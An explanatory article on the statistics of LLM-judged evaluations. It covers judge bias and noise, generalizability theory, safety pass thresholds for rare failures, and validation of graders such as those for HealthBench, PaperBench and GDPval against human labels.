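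Badly written questions can also change rankings. *BenchMarker* (2026) ranked ten models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without the questions its toolkit had flagged as flawed. Removing questions with writing errors moved models by up to two places, more than removing questions at random did. The rankings didn't change when the paper removed questions that had leaked onto the internet or that models could answer by a shortcut.

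### Two close models

When an LLM judge does the scoring, a small lead is rarely good evidence that one model is better. A 3-point lead could come entirely from the judge being more lenient towards one model, since LLM judges' pass rates on two models' correct answers have differed by as much as 24 points.

Changes in the judge's instructions can be enough to reverse an order. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that counted as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even so, it was the highest of the six under every prompt, so that conclusion survives the choice of prompt. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet does not:

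| Prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each claim, first wording | 15.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Judges the whole response, first wording | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% |

Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt is right. The main analysis also used a single judge, which was one of the six models, and would not detect any bias that judge had under all 12 prompts.

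A judge still has to be measured even if it gives the same scores when run again. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its score exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B only 92.3%, but Qwen's scores were closer to people's. Results from another benchmark don't remove the need to measure the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds that judges change rank between three standard tests of judges, and that swapping the order of the two answers makes most judges reverse their verdicts more often on a harder test.

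Repeated runs do measure random noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that 13.6% of verdicts would change if a judge ran again with its randomness setting at 1, and warns that this could reverse gaps of up to 10 points. If the changes go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the gap between two models with 100 questions each would typically move by about 5 points. A 3-point lead could then easily reverse, but a 10-point lead rarely would.

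In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), most of the noise in a leaderboard came from the choice of test questions rather than from the judge. Between two and seven of nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate, and a judge with no randomness would have made almost no difference. The remedy in such a case is to add more questions.

### A safety pass mark for a rare failure

A developer may want to show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of requests. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, translate such a limit into a limit on what the judge flags. If α is the highest acceptable failure rate, TPR the share of failures that the judge flags and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then:

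limit on flagged responses = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the limit is 2.88%. A model that never fails would still have 2% of its responses flagged, so less than a percentage point separates a perfect model from an unacceptable one. A small mistake about the FPR can therefore change the decision. The table shows the true failure rate when the judge flags exactly 2.88% of responses:

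| Actual FPR | True failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 0.4% |

A developer can't tell which of these rows applies without measuring the judge, so this evaluation has to include its evaluator. Feng and colleagues estimate both rates from human labels, then lower the limit to allow for uncertainty, which keeps the chance of passing an unsafe model close to a chosen level such as 5%.

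For rare failures, the human labels may be more useful on their own. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5% and the developer has 1,000 human labels and 100,000 verdicts from this judge. By Feng and colleagues' formulas, the model would pass only about 24% of the time. If the developer ignored the judge and passed the model whenever people found at most four failures in the 1,000, it would pass about 44% of the time, at a similar risk of passing an unsafe one. The judge would help only if its FPR were below about 0.2%. (These figures are rough, since the formulas rely on approximations that Feng and colleagues warn may be imprecise for rare failures.)

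The human labels also need checking. If people wrongly label 1% of safe responses as failures, a perfect model will appear to be right at the 1% limit. A second person can reread every response marked as a failure, perhaps 15 out of 1,000. Suppose two failures remain. Allowing for chance, the rate at which people find failures is then below about 0.63%, so the true rate could reach 1% only if they missed more than a third of the failures. If the failures are obvious, such as working instructions for a weapon, missing that many is implausible and no further check is needed. If they are subtle, someone has to measure how many the readers miss.

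## How is an evaluation built when its judges are part of what is measured?

An evaluation that measures its own judges needs a place to record the results. HELM, a framework from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is a useful starting point because it spells out the structure of a large evaluation. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced HELM, gives each model a table. Each row is a scenario, which combines a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about news articles in English. Each column is a kind of metric, such as accuracy, bias, toxicity or efficiency. The original core had 16 scenarios and 7 kinds of metric, and the researchers filled 98 of the 112 cells.

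Each cell is an average over many items, so the underlying data contain one score for every model, item and metric. This is enough when a program scores answers against a key. But in *VHELM* (2024), the version for models that also read images, a person or another model can assign the score, from 1 to 5, so the average in the cell depends on who assigned the scores.

Later versions of HELM rely on judges more heavily. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) combines five safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, HELM Safety sends the requests directly and uses its own safety classifier as the judge. The original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different classifier. A model can therefore have two HarmBench scores that differ because of the attacks, the judge or both.

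In the medical version, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, had a jury of three LLMs score the answers for 13 of 35 benchmarks. (HELM itself went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its project page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.)

The natural extension is to add the judge as a dimension, so that each score belongs to a model, an item, a metric and a judge. In a fully crossed design, every judge grades every model's answer to every item, which can be expensive. By Bedi and colleagues' upper estimates, running GPT-4o mini on all of MedHELM cost $39 and grading its answers with the jury cost $766.

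### Splitting the variance among its sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on educational testing, fits data of this shape. The severity models of item response theory estimate how strict each judge is. Generalizability theory asks how much a score would typically change with other judges or other items. For a single metric, it treats each score as a sum:

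score = overall average + model + item + judge + (model × item) + (model × judge) + (item × judge) + remainder

The judge term is the judge's general severity. The model × judge term is the amount a judge adds to or subtracts from a particular model's score beyond that severity. The remainder includes random changes from one run to the next. Each term has its own variance, which an evaluator can estimate from a crossed design.

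Suppose one model's pass/fail scores vary from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.45, as they would at a pass rate of about 72%, and judges' severity varies with a standard deviation of 0.03. Ignoring the other terms, the standard error of the model's score with n_i items and n_j judges is

√(0.45²/n_i + 0.03²/n_j)

| Items | One judge | Four judges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 points | 4.7 points |
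| 1,000 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

With one judge, going from 1,000 items to 10,000 barely reduces the standard error, because the second term stays at 0.03². Four judges on 1,000 items give a smaller standard error with fewer than half as many verdicts. An evaluator who ignored the judge and used only the variation among the 10,000 items would report a standard error of 0.45 points, about a seventh of the right figure.

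Severity matters much less when the same judge grades two models. A judge that marks everything 3 points too low turns true scores of 72% and 70% into 69% and 67%, and the lead is still 2 points. If the judge also marks the better model down by another 2 points and the other up by 2, the lead becomes a deficit of 2 points. For two models with the same items and judges:

variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²(model × item)/n_i + σ²(model × judge)/n_j + σ²(remainder)/(n_i·n_j)]

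The main effects of items and judges cancel, but the model × judge interaction remains, and adding items doesn't reduce it. If its standard deviation is 0.02, or 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two models is at least 2.8 points (√2 × 2) with one judge and at least 1.4 points with four.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using the theory with LLM raters, separates relative error, which can change the order of the things rated, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect them all. Only relative error matters for a leaderboard, but anyone setting a safety pass mark has to allow for absolute error, which includes the judge's severity.

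A model × judge term can arise without favouritism. Judges with a lower Youden's J shrink the gaps between models more, and under the theory this difference counts as an interaction even when every judge puts the models in the right order.

The evaluator also has to decide which judges the result should generalize to. The tutorial recommends treating judges as a random sample if the conclusion is meant to hold for competent LLMs in general, and as fixed if the same set will always do the grading. With fixed judges, the score partly measures the judges' own preferences, so a leaderboard that always uses GPT-4.1 can produce very precise scores that are specific to GPT-4.1.

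### What 350,000 verdicts show

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated these components for 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts). The items came from three public benchmarks and a set Anand had screened for items on which systems' scores differed widely. Nine judges each scored the answers three times, from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between systems made up less than 5% of the variance in scores.

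Anand's measure of reliability is the variance between systems divided by that variance plus the relative error variance. With a single judge, unlimited items bring it only as far as

σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

The table gives this ceiling for six current judges and for all nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a duplicate. The last column shows how many judges are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional standard, with 30 items and three runs.

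| Items from | Ceiling, six judges | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed (six / nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened set | 0.93 | 0.75 | 1 / 2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1 / 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 3 / 7 |
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5 / 25 |

The first MT-Bench figure is 0.798, so a single judge falls just short of 0.8. The same benchmark can need 5 judges or 25, depending on which judges the evaluator considers acceptable, so a reliability figure means little without a list of the acceptable judges.

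Changing the judges' instructions helped more than adding judges. Anand had used one general rubric for every benchmark. Switching to MT-Bench's own prompt, which uses a 1-to-10 scale and includes some reference answers, cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3 on matched data. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, though this test covered only 11 systems and four judges. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first, and the advantage reached 25 points for one system.

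With a limit of 120 verdicts per system on MT-Bench, the most precise design was 30 items, four judges and one run. Repeating the same judge was not worthwhile at any limit Anand tried. Resampling only the items, a common way to get a confidence interval, made the intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. Their median was 0.17 points on a 0–5 scale, and all were below 0.54, the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect with MT-Bench's 80 items. That threshold is rather high because it comes from the nine-judge panel. Using only the six current judges would lower it to about 0.4, assuming nothing changed except how much the judges disagree about systems. That is still more than twice the median improvement. But many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself, and a judge probably treats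 two such similar systems more alike than it treats two of Anand's 42. The published improvements are therefore less certain than reported, but this doesn't show that most are false.

People would not necessarily judge more consistently than LLMs. On an older set of human-rated news summaries, the ratio of raters' disagreement about particular systems to the real variation between systems was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers.

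Reliability also depends on which systems or writers are being compared. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of MT-Bench score variance due to differences between systems fell to 2.8%. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), which compares human and LLM raters on an American school exam in Chinese, cites earlier work that found a similar problem in automated essay marking. In that work, the software was about as reliable as people for most pupils, but struggling writers needed more essays or more ratings for reliable enough scores.

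### Benchmarks that publish a test of their grader

Generalizability theory measures how far judges agree with one another, so an evaluator still needs human labels to check whether the judges are right. Some benchmarks publish this check. HealthBench, from OpenAI, uses physicians' criteria for answers to health questions. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and a judge checked each attempt against a long list of requirements. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models' work with that of professionals on tasks from 44 occupations.

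| Benchmark | Grader | Human labels | Grader's agreement | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 60,896 physicians' grades | Macro-F1 0.71 | About 0.68 between physicians (estimate) |
| PaperBench | o3-mini | Graded attempts at 5 papers | F1 0.83 | 0.49 for random verdicts |
| GDPval | GPT-5 | Experts' comparisons on 208 tasks | 65.7% | 70.8% between experts |
| MedHELM | Jury of three LLMs | Ratings of 56 answers | ICC 0.47 | 0.43 between clinicians |

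F1 for a label is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the judge's uses of that label that are right and the fraction of the label's true cases that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the labels "met" and "not met". The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. All of these measures equal 1 for perfect agreement, but 0.71 on one can't be compared with 0.47 on another.

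*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the HealthBench test on 3,000 of the graded items and got a macro-F1 of 0.707, compared with the original 0.709. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians marked 77% of items as met and disagreed on 22.5%. If any two physicians disagree at that rate, one physician scored against another would have a macro-F1 of about 0.68, so GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. A grader that always answered "met" would get 0.44.

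However, the physicians' grades cover only 34 criteria that HealthBench uses in many conversations. When *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, 85% of the 41,180 criteria were specific to one conversation. The published test doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 grades conversation-specific criteria.

PaperBench's judge seems to behave differently on the test data and on the agents' work. It was right about 83% of requirements in attempts that people had written or adapted from the original code. If it wrongly passed 17% of unmet requirements in the main experiment too, an agent that achieved nothing would score about 17%. But three of the agents scored between 2.6% and 4.1%, so the judge must have passed far fewer of their unmet requirements. One reason is that an attempt automatically fails every requirement about results if it has no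 script for running its experiments. The published error rates are therefore not suitable for correcting the agents' scores.

Fifty-six answers are too few to establish Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that MedHELM's jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians. The 95% interval for the jury's ICC runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On notes of doctors' appointments, a count of words shared with a reference text agreed with clinicians better than the jury did (0.45 versus 0.31). On health questions, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning did slightly better than the jury (0.67 versus 0.63).

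*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, has a stronger design. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, graded the same 82,500 decisions, and the researchers compared the judge with each group. The two sets of grades also show how closely the groups of experts agree with each other on the items used to test the judge.

### Which claims can a judged score support?

Even if a grader matches physicians on every criterion, the criteria may not measure good medical advice. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity belongs to a particular claim made from a test's results, not to the test itself. They distinguish claims about a criterion, which we can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook algebra questions, from claims about a construct, which we can't, such as mathematical reasoning. A claim needs more evidence the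 further it is from what the evaluator measured.

They list five kinds of validity to check:

- content validity, whether the test covers the relevant material
- external validity, whether the result holds in other settings
- criterion validity, whether the score predicts or matches an accepted standard
- construct validity, whether the score reflects the intended quality rather than something else
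- consequential validity, whether using the score leads to good outcomes

The main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer similar questions, but weak evidence that it can reason generally. Supporting the broader claim would require showing that the score doesn't mostly reflect memorized knowledge.

A judge adds one more step between the score and the claim. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives a model 60% on HealthBench:

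| Claim | What the evaluator has to show |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 would give it about 60% on similar conversations | The conversations are a fair sample, and repeated runs agree (content and external validity) |
| Physicians would give it about 60% | GPT-4.1's errors on this model's answers are small or corrected (criterion validity) |
| It gives good medical advice | The criteria reward good advice and little else (construct validity) |
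| Clinics should offer it to patients | Patients do better with it than without it (consequential validity) |

More judges and more runs help mainly with the claim in the first row. In Anand's analysis of news summaries, increasing the evaluation from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation with experts' ranking of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. On the public benchmarks, the length of answers explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. The extra judges made the score more repeatable but couldn't remove a preference for length that they all shared.

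The rubric can also be at fault. Bedi and colleagues argue that HealthBench's criteria reward exhaustive, risk-averse answers, which suit a chatbot that advises patients on its own but not an assistant that works with a doctor.

A judge may also be valid for one criterion but not another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven criteria, and juries improved agreement only slightly. The paper recommends testing a judge on each criterion separately, because a judge that can recognize a complete answer may not recognize a dangerous one.

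### A report on GDPval's grader

Papers often leave out details that readers need to assess a judge. In Anand's audit of papers that compare systems with an LLM judge, 91% named the judge, but only 39% gave its exact version, 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation, and 16% controlled for the order of the answers.

GDPval is a good benchmark on which to try out a fuller report, because Patwardhan and colleagues published an unusual amount about their grader. They used human experts for their main results and offer the automated grader as a cheaper, experimental substitute. A report on it could look like this:

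| What a reader needs | GDPval's automated grader |
|---|---|
| Who judges | GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, which is also one of the models tested |
| Possible verdicts | The model's work is better, the professional's is better, or a tie |
| What it can't judge | 12 of 220 tasks, for example those that need the internet |
| Agreement with experts | 65.7%, against 70.8% between experts; a tie counts as half agreement with a win or a loss |
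| Agreement by model | Published; lower on capable OpenAI models |
| Repeated runs | Three |
| Confusion matrix for each model | Not in the appendix on the grader |
| Order of the two pieces of work | Not in the appendix on the grader |
| Model × judge variance | Impossible to estimate from a single judge |
| Claims it supports | A rough estimate of experts' preferences; Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading |

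The missing confusion matrices matter because a grader that always picked the professional's work would agree with the experts at least 85% of the time on a model that lost 85% of its comparisons. On Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, the same grader would be guaranteed only about 52% agreement.

The agreement rate also doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too harsh towards a model. Patwardhan and colleagues link the lower agreement on OpenAI's models to models' tendency to favour their own answers, but a grader that was too harsh on those models would produce the same drop. Publishing each model's win rate from the grader beside its win rate from the experts would show which way the grader erred. This would require no new labels, because experts made nine comparisons per task for each model in the main results.

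Someone testing a new model doesn't have those labels, and each expert comparison takes over an hour. With one hundred comparisons, the model's win rate would be known only to within about 10 points, and the grader would add very little precision. If the model and the professionals are evenly matched and there are no ties, 65.7% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, even unlimited verdicts from the grader would then help only as much as about 11 more expert comparisons.
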